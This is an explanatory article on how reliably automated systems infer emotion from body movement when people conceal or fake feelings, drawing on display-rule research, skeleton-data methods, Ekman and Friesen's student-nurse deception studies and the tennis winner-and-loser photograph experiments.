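# How reliable is automated emotion recognition from body movement when people hide or fake what they feel?

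## What a machine measures when it reads emotion from movement

Automated emotion recognition from body movement uses computers to infer what a person feels from posture, gesture, gait (the manner of walking) or small movements of the head and hands. It is a branch of affective computing, the field that builds systems to recognise or simulate human emotion. For most of that field's history, researchers worked on faces and voices. *Survey on Emotional Body Gesture Recognition* (Noroozi, Corneanu and colleagues, 2018) still reported that about 95% of the literature used the face as its source. Work on the body has grown since then, because software can now track a person's joints in ordinary video and a camera can pick up a body's movements from farther away than a face. *Emotion Recognition from Skeleton Data* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists mental health monitoring, safe driving and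 security surveillance among the uses.

In some of these settings, people have reasons to hide what they feel or fake an emotion. A nervous traveller wants to look calm at a checkpoint, and an employee under a camera wants to look keen. How useful a system's output is in these cases depends on what the system measures.

### Felt, displayed and perceived emotion

A waiter learns just before a shift that a close friend is seriously ill. The sadness the waiter experiences is the *felt emotion*, which others can learn only from the waiter's own report or infer from the situation. On the restaurant floor the waiter stands straight, walks briskly and smiles. This behaviour is the *displayed emotion*. A customer concludes that the waiter is in a good mood, which is the *perceived emotion*. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), a study of social media posts, similarly separates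 a writer's private state from the attempt to share it and from how readers interpret the result.

A camera above a restaurant's tables records only a waiter's outward behaviour. The system behind it has usually learned from labels made by observers who watched clips and wrote down the emotion they saw. Like the waiter's customers, these observers could judge only by appearances, so the system learns to reproduce that kind of judgement. If its developers then test it against more labels of the same kind, it is marked correct when it labels a waiter who acts cheerful as cheerful, whatever he feels.

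Observers' labels differ from people's own reports even when nobody is trying to hide anything. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) gave video of people working with robots to a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. They compared its descriptions of the people's emotions with descriptions written by humans, using a similarity score that reaches 1 when two texts match in meaning. The model scored 0.860 against outside observers' descriptions. In a second experiment, where a robot either delivered items correctly or stopped too far away, it scored 0.693 against participants' descriptions of their own feelings. The two scores come from different tasks, and even a poor description can score high. An older system with output like "neutral person, scissors, chair" scored 0.771 against the observers. Hong and colleagues still think the score most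 likely dropped because the model, like an observer, has no access to the inner state.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, found a larger gap in speech between the emotion observers perceive and the emotion speakers report. They trained models on observers' ratings of podcast clips and scored them with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. On unscripted monologues, their audio model reached 0.48 against observers' ratings of activation (how calm or excited the speaker seemed) but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. The observers' activation ratings also showed no agreement with the speakers', so models trained on observers' ratings had little chance of learning what the speakers felt. For valence (how negative or positive the emotion was), most of the models reached about 0.3 against the speakers' ratings,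 rising to between 0.6 and 0.8 on passages that mattered a great deal to the speaker personally. The study used voice and text, so its numbers do not carry over to movement. They are still a warning for movement research, because the surveyed studies of body movement find that activation, which they usually call arousal, accounts for most of the emotional variation in how people move.

### Display rules

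The waiter's smile follows a convention. The American psychologist Paul Ekman coined the term *display rules* for social norms about "who can show which emotion to whom, and when". Ekman believed that the underlying expressions were universal, and he recalls in *Are facial expressions universal or culturally specific?* that he needed the idea to explain why anthropologists such as Margaret Mead had come to think expressions differed by culture.

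People can manage a display in several ways. They can strengthen it, as mourners may do with sadness at a funeral, or weaken it, as a sad guest may do at a wedding (both examples are from Maricopa Community Colleges teaching material). They can neutralise it, like a card player who keeps a poker face over an unbeatable hand. They can mask an emotion by displaying a different one, as the waiter does. Employers in service jobs around the world tend to expect this "service with a smile", according to *The Impact of Non-normative Displays of Emotion in the Workplace*. People can also simulate an emotion when they feel none, as when someone beams at a guest whose arrival leaves them indifferent.

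Psychologists measure these norms with questionnaires. Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues (2005), in *Development and Validation of a Measure of Display Rule Knowledge*, asked people to choose among responses such as amplifying, de-amplifying or masking an emotion. Monaghan, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *The Expression Regulation Scale (ERS)*, replaced the choice with a slider from −100 (hide the emotion completely) through 0 (express it as felt) to 100 (express much more than felt). In their study, 1,013 UK residents set the slider for 64 emotions, in public and in private, with people close to them and people less close. The answers separated the emotions into those that build harmony, such as joy, those that show vulnerability, such as sadness, and those that disrupt, such as anger.

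The gap between what people feel and what they show varies systematically with the emotion, the people present, the place and the culture, so a machine can't remove it by averaging over many people. *Unlocking the Emotional World of Visual Media* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a Japanese norm against openly showing negative emotion and a more permissive American norm. Under the Japanese norm, observers often take a smile as an attempt to hide negative emotion. A system that learned what smiles mean from one population would misread some smiles in the other.

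### From video to emotion label

These systems usually start with a recording of the body. Laboratories have long used suits with motion sensors or optical motion capture, in which infrared cameras follow reflective markers on the joints. Microsoft's Kinect depth camera made recording cheaper from about 2011. Since 2017, pose-estimation programs such as OpenPose have been able to find the joints in ordinary video, so a person no longer has to wear markers or sensors, or even cooperate.

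The recording becomes *skeleton data*, the positions of the joints over time. One widely used collection, in which 16 Polish actors perform seven emotions, records three coordinates for each of 25 joints 30 times a second, or 2,250 numbers per second. Skeleton data leave out the face, the clothes and the room. Lu and colleagues consider this an advantage for privacy, but it also means that nothing in the data distinguishes a mourner from someone carrying a heavy bag.

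Software then reduces these numbers to *features*, quantities that researchers expect to vary with emotion. The simplest is speed, the distance a joint moves between two frames multiplied by the number of frames per second. A program can measure how open a posture is by computing the area of the triangle between the hands and the neck, which grows as the arms spread. It can measure symmetry by comparing the left side of the body with the right. Such features rest on reasonably consistent findings about how people move when they act out an emotion or are in the corresponding mood. Sad walkers take shorter, slower steps and swing their arms less. Happy and angry walkers both speed up, which makes speed a better guide to arousal than to the particular emotion.

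Some researchers also use Laban Movement Analysis, a notation from dance that describes the quality of a movement, such as whether it is strong or light, sudden or sustained, free or held back, rising or sinking. In the experiments that Wang and colleagues review, sadness went with a passive, heavy use of the body's weight, a sinking shape and a dropped head. The qualities that viewers used to recognise an emotion were largely the same ones that brought it on when people performed them. Any action can have these qualities, so they could in principle show in a reach for a cup as well as in a gesture. However, Wang and colleagues note that the standard skeleton has only three points along the torso, too few to catch the subtle chest movements that accompany authentic emotion.

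The features go to a *classifier*, a statistical rule that developers fit to labelled examples until it predicts the labels with few errors. It outputs either a category, such as "sad", or a position on scales of valence and arousal.

Deep neural networks learn their own features directly from the joint coordinates instead of using hand-written ones. In a common design, the graph convolutional network, the joints are points, the bones are the links between them, and each layer combines information from neighbouring joints and moments. This approach has dominated work on gait since 2020, but it is not always more accurate than using hand-written features. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, simple networks with hand-written features all scored above 95% on two collections of acted emotions, while networks that worked from raw coordinates scored between 65% and 74%. The collections are small,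 so a large network has little to learn from.

Using deep networks does not change where the labels come from. In many studio collections, the label is the emotion that the experimenter asked an actor to perform. In E-Gait, a collection of about 2,200 walks, ten people judged each walk and the majority judgment became the label. Collections cut from films also take their labels from viewers. EMOGAIT comes closer to felt emotion because its 60 participants walked after watching emotional film clips, but its labels still depend on the assumption that each clip produced the intended emotion. A system can match any of these labels perfectly without providing any information about a feeling that the person hid.

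### How researchers score a system

Researchers score a system against the *ground truth*, the answers they treat as correct. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the system's output matches the ground truth, and it means little unless compared with the score from guessing. Guessing among eight equally common emotions is right 12.5% of the time. One early study reached 36% to 48% on eight acted emotions, which is well above chance but still wrong more often than right. The score to beat is higher when some categories are more common than others. If 80% of people are not sad, a program that always answers "not sad" is 80% accurate.

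Scores also depend on whether the people in the test appear in the training data, because a classifier can learn that a particular actor stamps when angry. *Testing on unseen people* prevents this by holding back all of a person's recordings until the test. In Lu and colleagues' tables, one study of five people scored 91.8% when clips from the same person could appear in both the training and test data, and 84.6% on unseen people. In a study of twelve people, the score fell from 62.3% to 54.2%, with a spread of about 29 points around the lower average, so the system worked well for some people and very badly for others. Most of the scores above 95% for hand-written features come from tests that split the recordings into ten parts and held out each part in turn. The highest, 99.99%, comes from a test that held out a single portion of the recordings. Neither procedure by itself keeps an actor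 out of the training data. All these performers were trying to show the labelled emotion, not hide it.

When a clip can show several emotions, researchers often use *mean average precision* instead of accuracy. Suppose three of ten clips show sadness, and a system that ranks all ten from most to least likely to be sad puts those three at ranks 1, 3 and 6. Precision at each of those ranks is the share of clips up to that point that show sadness, which is 1/1 (1.00), 2/3 (0.67) and 3/6 (0.50). The average of the three, 0.72, is the average precision for sadness, and the mean over all the emotions is the final score, which runs from 0 to 1. For each emotion, a random ranking of a large collection scores about the share of clips that show that emotion, so 0.2 is poor for a common emotion and good for a rare one.

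None of these measures shows whether the ground-truth labels are correct. *Reliability* is getting the same answer each time, and *validity* is getting the right one. A program that labels the waiter cheerful on every run is reliable but wrong about his feelings. Human labels can fall short even on reliability. For *Chehre* (2026), a collection of videos of emotional expressions, 1,242 viewers chose the label that best fitted each video, and their agreement was 0.305 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Taking a majority vote makes such labels more consistent, but if most viewers take the waiter's smile at face value, it also makes the wrong label more consistent.

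### What a slump is worth

Even a reliable link between a movement and a feeling becomes less useful when people hide or fake what they feel. In an invented example, one in five people in a group of 1,000 is sad; this share is the *base rate*. Sad people slump 70% of the time and everyone else slumps 20% of the time. A camera detects slumps without error. How likely is a person who slumps to be sad?

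Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(sad | slump) = P(slump | sad) × P(sad) ÷ [P(slump | sad) × P(sad) + P(slump | not sad) × P(not sad)]

The probability that a person who slumps is sad equals the number of sad people who slump divided by the number of all people who slump. With the numbers above, this is 0.70 × 0.20 ÷ (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80), or 0.14 ÷ 0.30, which is 0.47. Observing a slump therefore raises the probability of sadness from 0.20 to 0.47, but more than half of the people who slump are not sad.

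| Invented case | Sad people who slump (of 200) | Others who slump (of 800) | Probability that a slump means sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody manages the display | 140 | 160 | 0.47 |
| Sad people hide it and slump 30% of the time | 60 | 160 | 0.27 |
| Sad people hide it, and others slump for effect 40% of the time | 60 | 320 | 0.16 |

In the bottom row, the probability that a slumped person is sad is below the base rate. Slumping is now more common among people who are not sad, so it is weak evidence against sadness, but a classifier that learned from the top row would treat it as evidence for sadness. New training data would fix this only if the labels recorded what people felt, because observers who take a slump for sadness would keep labeling slumped people as sad.

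Accuracy obscures much of a program's unreliability. A program that calls every slumping person sad correctly classifies 780 of the 1,000 people in the top row, but it would classify 800 correctly if it called nobody sad. In the bottom row, it classifies 540 correctly.

### Context or leakage

Whether emotion can be read from movement depends on how often people who feel the emotion make a given movement and how often people who don't feel it make the same movement.

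Some researchers argue that movement has no fixed emotional meaning outside its context, which would make the second rate unstable. People slump because they are tired or because the chair is low. Hong and colleagues describe the same problem with faces, where systems classify a frown of concentration as anger. Wang and colleagues believe that movement qualities do carry emotion, but they agree that every movement mixes a practical purpose with an expressive one, and that a system has to separate the two before it can interpret either. If emotional meaning does depend on context, a rate measured in a studio, among actors with an emotion to convey, may not hold in an airport queue.

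The opposing view is that movement carries usable information because people control it poorly. They attend to their words and faces and neglect their hands and feet, so the first rate should stay high even when they are hiding something. This idea of *leakage*, behaviour that reveals the concealed feeling itself, goes back to Ekman and Friesen's *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969). Popular versions go further and assign meanings to single gestures. Noroozi and colleagues, for instance, write that hands behind the back mark an insincere speaker. Lu and colleagues are more cautious about what movement reveals, and recommend recording brain activity when people intentionally suppress the outward signs. Testing whether the first rate stays high requires people who are hiding a feeling that the experimenter knows they have.

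## Student nurses hiding disgust: does the body betray what the face conceals?

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen filmed student nurses who were watching a film of amputations and burns while assuring an interviewer that it was pleasant. The nurses were hiding a strong feeling, and the experimenters knew roughly what it was because they had chosen the film and asked the nurses to rate their emotions afterwards. Collections of acted emotion have neither a hidden strong feeling nor this evidence of what the person felt. Ekman and Friesen expected people who saw only the nurses' bodies to catch more of the lies than people who saw only their faces, for reasons that go back to the 1969 paper on leakage.

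### Why people guard the face and forget the feet

Ekman and Friesen started from *sending capacity*, or how much a part of the body can convey. It depends on how quickly the part can form a signal, how many distinguishable signals it can form and how easily other people can see it. The face ranks highest. An expression often lasts about half a second, the facial muscles produce a great many patterns, and little hides them except sunglasses, make-up or hair. The legs and feet rank lowest because they move slowly, must support a standing person and are often hidden under tables. The hands fall in between. Ten fingers can form perhaps as many patterns as the face, but they take longer, and people can put their hands in their pockets without looking odd.

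Other people's reactions follow the same order. *External feedback* is anything a listener does that shows a person their movement has been noticed. People remark on a scowl and hold the scowler responsible for it. They may watch gesturing hands, but they look away when someone scratches or picks, because staring at such behaviour seems as rude as doing it. Ekman and Friesen give the example of a driver who grooms at the wheel as if alone in a bathroom, while anyone caught watching is embarrassed. People hardly ever comment on foot movements.

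*Internal feedback* is awareness of what one's own body is doing and the ability to repeat a movement on purpose. Ekman and Friesen reasoned that people learn to keep track of their faces when others comment on them. People also have more words for facial expressions than for foot movements, which makes the expressions easier to recall and reproduce.

To conceal a feeling, a person has to use this kind of control to hold back its signs and usually to show something else instead, as the waiter does with a smile. Ekman and Friesen argued that people can do both with the face. People can also hold back their hands, by clasping or hiding them, but seldom use them to fake anything, and they pay least attention to their legs and feet. The parts of the body that normally convey least should therefore reveal most about a hidden feeling. The face can still give a feeling away, because it reacts so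 fast that an expression can begin before the person is able to stop it. Ekman and Friesen called these brief expressions *micro-expressions* and thought that most onlookers miss them.

Two kinds of hand movement matter most in the experiments that followed. An *illustrator* is a gesture that illustrates speech, such as holding the palms apart to show the size of a box. An *adaptor* is a habitual self-touching or fidgeting movement, such as rubbing, scratching or picking. Ekman and Friesen traced adaptors to actions that children learn to deal with bodily needs and emotions, and that adults keep in fragments without noticing. Someone who smiles while tearing at a fingernail may be leaking the tension behind the smile. A speaker who is busy faking enthusiasm may forget to use illustrators. Their absence is a *deception clue*, behaviour that suggests a person is hiding something without revealing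 what it is.

The theory applies to people who badly want to deceive someone who is trying to find them out. Ekman and Friesen made exceptions for actors, dancers, shrewd negotiators and successful used-car salesmen, who either have practised watching their own bodies or feel no guilt about deceiving. They also wrote that once people know their hands and feet give them away, the leakage "should be relatively easy to eliminate". This applies to anyone who knows that a camera is reading their movements.

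### Posture and gait

Ekman and Friesen left posture and gait out of their theory. They explained in footnotes that people know well how they ought to sit or stand in a given situation, and that everyone can see whether they do. A person who wants to give a false impression can therefore adopt the right posture. They also thought that training easily changes posture and gait, as it does in some occupations. They concluded that posture would rarely give away anyone who cared about concealment.

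They offered no measurements to support this, but it poses a problem for automated systems. Much of the software described in the previous section measures how open a posture is, how far the head drops or how long the stride is, and some collections contain only people walking. Leakage theory gives no reason to expect such a system to detect what a person is hiding if that person straightens up and walks briskly. The movements that the theory does single out are harder to capture. A gesture is an illustrator because of its connection with speech, and skeleton data contain no speech, so a program that uses only joint positions cannot distinguish an illustrator from a similar movement unrelated to speech.

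Posture shifts are a partial exception. Ekman and Friesen reported early evidence that liars change position more often, and a 1975 interview study by other researchers suggested the same. The evidence is thin, and in a more recent experiment with mock thieves, participants moved their torsos too rarely for the researchers to analyse.

### Two psychiatric patients

The first evidence for the theory came from films of 120 interviews with 40 psychiatric inpatients. In three of the interviews, with two women, Ekman and Friesen were confident that the patient was hiding something and that they knew what it was. One of the women had arrived with hallucinations and delusions. Nine days later she presented herself as healthy, but her interviewer and her psychiatrist thought she was still anxious and confused, and she later agreed.

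Ekman and Friesen showed the film without sound to 27 people who saw only her head and 28 who saw only her body. None of them knew that she was a patient. Of those who saw her head, 81% described her as friendly and 70% as cheerful, compared with 25% and 11% of those who saw her body. Only 18% of those who saw her head called her tense, compared with 68% of those who saw her body.

The contrast is large, but it comes from one woman. The other patient's films fitted the theory less well. She broke down and cried near the end of one interview, so both groups saw her distress. Ekman and Friesen acknowledged that with naturally occurring lies they could never be sure what a patient was hiding. They also had no evidence that the hand and foot movements in their theory had produced the observers' impressions. They needed to set up a lie themselves to get that evidence.

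### The nurses' interviews

Ekman and Friesen (1974) recruited student nurses because nurses have to hide distress from patients. This gave the participants a reason to try hard and justified showing them unpleasant films. According to *Smiles When Lying* (Ekman, Friesen and O'Sullivan, 1988), the researchers motivated the students further by having the dean of the nursing school invite them. They also told the students that the task previewed what they would face in an emergency room, and that experienced, successful nurses did well at it.

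Each nurse watched a film while an interviewer who could not see the screen asked how she felt. The film lasted about a minute, and the questions continued for two or three minutes after it ended. In the honest interview, the nurse watched a pleasant nature film and described her feelings frankly. In the deceptive one, she watched the amputations and burns and had to convince the interviewer that she was seeing another pleasant film. A hidden camera recorded both interviews. On a nine-point scale, the nurses rated their happiness at an average of 7.16 after the nature film and 0 after the gory one, when they rated their fear, disgust, sadness and pain between 4 and 5. The interviewer's guesses about who was lying were no better than chance.

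Five of the 21 nurses in the 1974 report could not keep up the lie and confessed during the interview, as did 10 of the 47 whom the researchers eventually recruited. The researchers excluded those who confessed. They also lost a few more nurses to mistakes and one refusal of consent, which left 31 for the later analyses. The results therefore apply only to people who can keep up such a lie for several minutes. The exclusions may also have removed the people whose movements would have been easiest to read.

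### What observers saw in the body

In the 1974 test, separate groups of untrained observers watched silent tapes of either the nurses' faces or their bodies and judged whether each nurse was being honest or deceptive. Among observers who had first seen a sample of each nurse behaving honestly, the body viewers did significantly better than the face viewers, who did no better than chance. *Detecting Deceptive Communication from Verbal, Visual and Paralinguistic Cues* (Hocking, 1976) gives the figures.

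| What observers watched | Honest interviews judged correctly | Deceptive interviews judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face only (48 observers) | 43.1% | 47.7% | 45.4% |
| Body only (55 observers) | 50.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |

Observers who had not seen the honest sample did no better when judging from the body than from the face. The body's advantage therefore depended on knowing how a particular person moves when she has nothing to hide, which is usually unknown for people filmed in public places.

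Even with the sample, the body was a weak guide. Observers who watched the body called 63.5% of the lying nurses deceptive, but also 49.9% of the honest ones. By Bayes' rule, a verdict of "deceptive" from such observers is right 56% of the time if half the people they judge are lying, and 12% of the time if one in ten is. In *Smiles When Lying*, Ekman and colleagues call the accuracy observers reach from the body "rather meager".

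The face viewers' errors also fit the theory. They called the honest nurses deceptive more often than the lying ones, which suggests that nurses looked more sincere when they were managing their faces. *Body Movement and Voice Pitch in Deceptive Interaction* (Ekman, Friesen and Scherer, 1976) found the same pattern when observers rated 16 of the nurses on scales such as relaxed or tense. The deceptive interviews made a better impression than the honest ones on people who saw only the nurses' faces, and a worse impression on people who saw only their bodies. These ratings are better evidence of leakage than the 1974 judgments because the observers knew nothing about the deception.

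### What the hands did

To find out what the observers might have been responding to, Ekman and colleagues counted the hand movements of the same 16 nurses. When the nurses lied, they used significantly fewer illustrators and their voices rose in pitch. They also shrugged slightly more, though that difference could easily have been due to chance. Adaptors and the total amount of hand movement did not change.

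Adaptors were no more common when the nurses lied, which is a problem for the theory, since it had treated them as the main form of leakage in the hands. Yet in the deceptive interviews, viewers of the body footage rated nurses who made more long adaptors as more awkward and tense, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.62. They were relying on a movement that did not distinguish lying from honesty, and a system trained on such observers' labels would learn the same association.

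*Face, Voice, and Body in Detecting Deceit* (Ekman, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 1991) tested how many of all 31 nurses each measure could classify correctly, since an average difference between two conditions can hide many exceptions. The study compared each nurse's honest interview with the deceptive one. A clear difference in the expected direction counted as a hit and a clear difference in the other direction as a miss. Otherwise, the nurse was left unclassified. Besides illustrators and pitch, the study measured two kinds of smile. Smiles of real enjoyment also involve the muscle around the eye, while masking smiles contain traces of a negative emotion.

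| Measure | Hits | Misses | Unclassified | Hits among those classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand illustrators | 12 | 8 | 11 | 60% |
| Both kinds of smile | 15 | 5 | 11 | 75% |
| Voice pitch | 18 | 5 | 8 | 78% |
| Smiles and pitch together | 19 | 3 | 9 | 86% |

Chance alone would produce 12 or more out of 20 about a quarter of the time, so the result for illustrators could well be luck. Across the full group of 31, the average number of illustrators still fell when the nurses lied, but the drop was no longer statistically significant. Ekman and colleagues left illustrators out of the combined measure. Illustrators, the only body movement scored in this way, were the least useful of the measures. The face revealed more once trained coders had examined it muscle by muscle, although the theory had predicted that it would deceive best. *Face and Tone of Voice in the Communication of Deception*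 (Zuckerman, Amidon and colleagues, 1982) found that tone of voice revealed more than the face did to people who were simply watching and listening.

The 86% figure leaves out the nine nurses whom the measures could not classify. Of all 31 nurses, the measures classified 61% correctly. The figure also does not come from testing on new people, because the expected direction of each difference was based on earlier findings from the same nurses' tapes. In addition, the method needs a recording of each person that is already known to be honest. Ekman and colleagues warned against using the results in any practical attempt to detect lies.

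### Disgust or deceit?

The nurses lied only when they felt bad and told the truth only when they felt good, so an observer who noticed tense hands could have been noticing disgust, the strain of lying or the fear of being caught. Ekman and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain in the 1988 paper that they mixed the sources on purpose to imitate a depressed patient who pretends to be well in order to leave hospital and commit suicide. Such a patient feels both anguish and fear of discovery. Separating disgust from the effects of lying would have required another interview, in which the nurses watched the amputations and described their feelings frankly.

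The honest interview also always came first, because pilot studies had shown that distress from the gruesome film spilled over into whatever followed. A nurse might gesture less in a later interview simply because she has become used to the questions or tired of them. The interviews also differed in their questioning, according to the critics Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023). Their *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* describes the deceptive interview as confrontational, with questions such as "Do you think I believe you?" Honest people may well become tense when asked that.

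This confusion makes lie detection unworkable but is less of a problem for emotion recognition. If the nurses' bodies showed disgust whether or not they were trying to hide it, a system that looks for disgust would have a signal to detect.

Hocking's experiment helps to separate the two possibilities. He filmed 16 students who planned careers in law enforcement and believed that their performance would affect them. They lied or told the truth about their feelings while looking at slides, some of which showed burn victims. They also lied or told the truth about facts, such as what a man in a video wore when a judge sentenced him. Then 730 observers judged the students under 14 conditions. Twelve used versions of the tapes that showed the head, the body or both, with or without sound, and in colour or black and white. In the other two, observers had only the sound or only a transcript.

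When the students were describing feelings, observers again did better from the body, catching 60% of the lies when they watched it without sound, against 50% when they watched the head. Those who watched the body were right about only 46% of the truthful statements, so their average was 53%. When the students were describing facts, observers did no better from the body, and if anything worse, catching 48% of the lies against 57% from the head. Hocking concluded that part of the 1974 result came from the nurses' emotional response to the films. A weakness of his experiment is that he showed the tapes to whole classes at once, and some viewers made comments that others could hear.

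Hocking also found that observers who saw the head and body together judged feelings less accurately than those who saw only the body, probably because they watched the face. Observers who saw only the body were the least confident in their judgments, even though they judged feelings more accurately than those who saw only the head, who were the most confident.

### What many studies add up to

The nurse experiments are a small part of a large literature on deception. In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined the results of 116 studies comparing the behaviour of liars and truth-tellers. According to Patterson and colleagues, 50 of the behaviours appeared in more than six studies, and only 14 of these differed reliably between the two groups. The strongest cue was how direct, relevant and personal a person's answers sounded, which depends on words and voice. Most cues that were at least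 partly nonverbal were unrelated to lying.

The typical difference was also very small. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Nonverbal cues to deception*, cite a median effect size of *d* = 0.10 across DePaulo's 158 cues. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. At 0.10, the groups overlap almost completely. If liars and truth-tellers are equally common and the behaviour follows a bell curve in both groups, the best possible cut-off sorts 52% of people correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

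Even these estimates may be too high. In *Lessons from Pinocchio* (2019), the psychologist Timothy Luke argued that small samples, few studies per cue and the tendency to publish positive results had inflated many of them. His simulations showed that research with these problems can't reliably distinguish real cues from false positives.

The experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates how unstable the cues are. They had 25 Chinese adults steal 200 yuan from a wallet and then deny it to an interviewer in police uniform, while another 25 truthfully denied the same theft. The liars touched or scratched themselves (movements called adaptors) 6.48 times a minute and the truth-tellers 3.17 times. The groups did not differ in illustrators or in leg and foot movements. This is the reverse of the 1976 result, in which illustrators changed and adaptors didn't. The difference in self-touching was also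 fragile. The liars varied enormously, and the result just missed the usual threshold for significance when the researchers didn't adjust for gender and social status.

Li and colleagues explain why the findings conflict. Lying can make people nervous, which should increase fidgeting. It can also take mental effort, which should reduce movement, and people who worry about looking guilty may keep still on purpose. The same lie could therefore make one person fidget and another keep still.

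### How well people judge

Human judges detect deception about as poorly as these weak cues would suggest. Patterson and colleagues report that a US government review of some 400 studies found observers to be 54% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Masip, reviewing several decades of research, concludes that training has improved accuracy only slightly. According to *Hiding and Detecting Deception*, a review chapter published by the National Academy Press, students tend to believe what they hear and people who detect lies professionally tend to disbelieve it, but both groups usually perform at chance and are confident in their judgments.

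In the 1991 paper, Ekman and his colleagues reported that some observers were 80% to 90% accurate, and that these people relied more on the face and voice than poor judges did. In *Lying and Nonverbal Behavior*, Ekman likewise found that most people do not use the most informative sources. But someone guessing on ten tapes will get at least eight right about once in 18 attempts, so any large group will contain some apparent experts. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo analyzed more than 200 studies and concluded that the best judges' scores were no higher than chance alone would produce.

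### What suppression does to movement

According to leakage theory, people hiding an emotion focus on controlling their face and overlook the rest of their body. In *Emotional Suppression* (1993), James Gross and Robert Levenson studied concealment without lying. They showed 85 people a short disgusting film and told some of them to behave so that an onlooker would not know they felt anything. These participants were less expressive and moved less than those who simply watched. Their heart rate fell, but other measures, such as skin conductance, indicated greater bodily arousal. They reported as much disgust as the other group.

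In this experiment, participants who tried to hide their feelings moved their bodies less, as well as their faces. Systems that infer arousal from the amount or speed of movement would therefore score a person suppressing strong disgust as calmer than one letting it show. But the participants sat watching a film with nobody to talk to, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens to gestures in conversation.

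### Do high stakes make a difference?

Patterson and colleagues list the belief that "the body never lies" among four persistent misconceptions about nonverbal communication. They accept that people may behave differently when they lie, but object that honest people do the same things when they are anxious, resent being suspected or dislike being put on the spot. Security and police programmes that rely on such cues would therefore flag many innocent people.

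Defenders of the leakage theory reply that most laboratory lies test it poorly, because students who lie about something trivial with nothing to lose have little emotion to leak. Ekman and colleagues argued that behaviour gives people away mainly when they are hiding an emotion they feel at that moment or are afraid of being caught. On this view, the average across more than a hundred studies is low because most of them lacked these conditions, and the nurses come closer to meeting them.

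Two experiments described in *Hiding and Detecting Deception* support this reply. Researchers varied how much the liars cared about succeeding. Observers who could see the liars caught the highly motivated ones more often than the others, while observers who had only their words caught them less often. The motivated liars seem to have controlled what they said but given themselves away in how they behaved. They were also stiffer and more inhibited, perhaps because they thought keeping still was safe. Their behavior was thus closer to the stillness of Gross and Levenson's participants than to the restless feet of the 1969 theory.

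Real high-stakes lies are harder to study, because researchers rarely know for certain who lied and almost never have a record of what the person felt. The findings that Li and colleagues summarise are mostly about the head and eyes. Suspects in police interviews blinked less when they lied, and high-stakes liars in other studies looked away and shook their heads more. These findings do not show that the hands and feet become more revealing as the stakes rise.

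High stakes also affect people who are telling the truth. An innocent suspect may be as frightened as a guilty one, and raising the pressure on both could make their behaviour more alike. Ekman accepted part of this. He held that no behaviour occurs only when people lie, and that observers must interpret each clue in light of the specific lie they suspect. The nurse experiments cannot show whether pressure has this effect, because no nurse had to tell the truth while she was frightened.

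## Athletes after a match: winners, losers and press conferences

Researchers made the student nurses feel disgust by showing them a gruesome film. Professional tennis produces strong feelings without an experimenter, and the score is a public record of what caused them. Psychologists have used tennis to test whether people can tell winners from losers in photographs taken just after a point. Computer scientists have used it to train systems that look for hidden feelings in the small movements players make at press conferences. Both groups treat the result as the ground truth, so they don't need observers to judge the emotions or actors to perform them. But players may well conceal their feelings from journalists, whereas they have no reason to do so when they have just won a point.

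### Photographs of winners and losers

Most laboratory tests of emotion recognition use posed faces. *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (Aviezer, Trope and Todorov, 2012) used photographs of people having real and intense feelings. Tennis suited this purpose because the stakes in top matches are very high and professional players react instantly to a critical point, according to the American radio station WRVO (2012).

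In the first of four experiments in Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), 15 people saw only athletes' faces, 15 saw only their bodies and 15 saw both. The people who saw only faces did no better than chance at telling positive feelings from negative ones. Those who saw the body, with or without the face, were far more accurate.

The researchers then put winners' faces on losers' bodies and the reverse. Viewers usually named the emotion that matched the body. The third experiment added faces showing other extremes, such as pain, pleasure, grief and joy. Viewers who saw only these faces labeled the positive ones negative more often than the negative ones. When these faces appeared on bodies, viewers again judged mostly by the body. In the last experiment, people imitated the expressions of winners and losers, and the researchers put the imitations on winning and losing bodies.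 A new group of viewers also tended to judge by the body. Todorov compares an extreme facial expression to music played so loudly that the speakers distort it.

### Why viewers credited the face

The viewers did not know where their information came from. Of those who saw face and body together, 53% said they had relied on the face, although the first group had learned nothing from the face alone. The researchers also described the pictures to a separate group that did not see them. In that group, 80% said they would judge by the face alone, 20% by face and body together, and none by the body alone.

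Aviezer and colleagues explain this as an illusion. An ambiguous face on a triumphant body looks triumphant to viewers, so they honestly report having read the feeling from the face.

An annotator who watches a whole person and reports a happy face may have taken the happiness from the raised arms. If a developer then crops the picture to the face and trains a system on that label, the cropped picture may not contain the evidence for it. Asking annotators which cue they used does not solve the problem, because they may be wrong about that too.

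FORRT's *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists two attempts by other researchers to repeat parts of the work. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues found that people again rated winning bodies as more positive than losing ones, by a margin that chance would produce about once in 7,500 tries. They compared only bodies, so their result confirms the finding about bodies but doesn't test the one about faces. Pillaud, Chassaing-Monjou and Cottin (2026), in *I react to bodies but not faces*, ran five experiments and again found the effect on people's ratings of how positive or negative the pictures were. Some of their other results did not fit as well, and FORRT lists the outcome as mixed.

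### What the face still contains

A face can be informative even when viewers fail to read it. In *Thrill of victory or agony of defeat?*, researchers coded individual muscle movements in the tennis players' faces and found that winners smiled and opened their mouths more than losers did. They then gave viewers correct or incorrect information about these differences, and the viewers' ratings hardly changed. Similarly, trained coders could measure differences in the nurses' smiles that most observers missed. A computer that measures muscle movements could in principle do better than the viewers.

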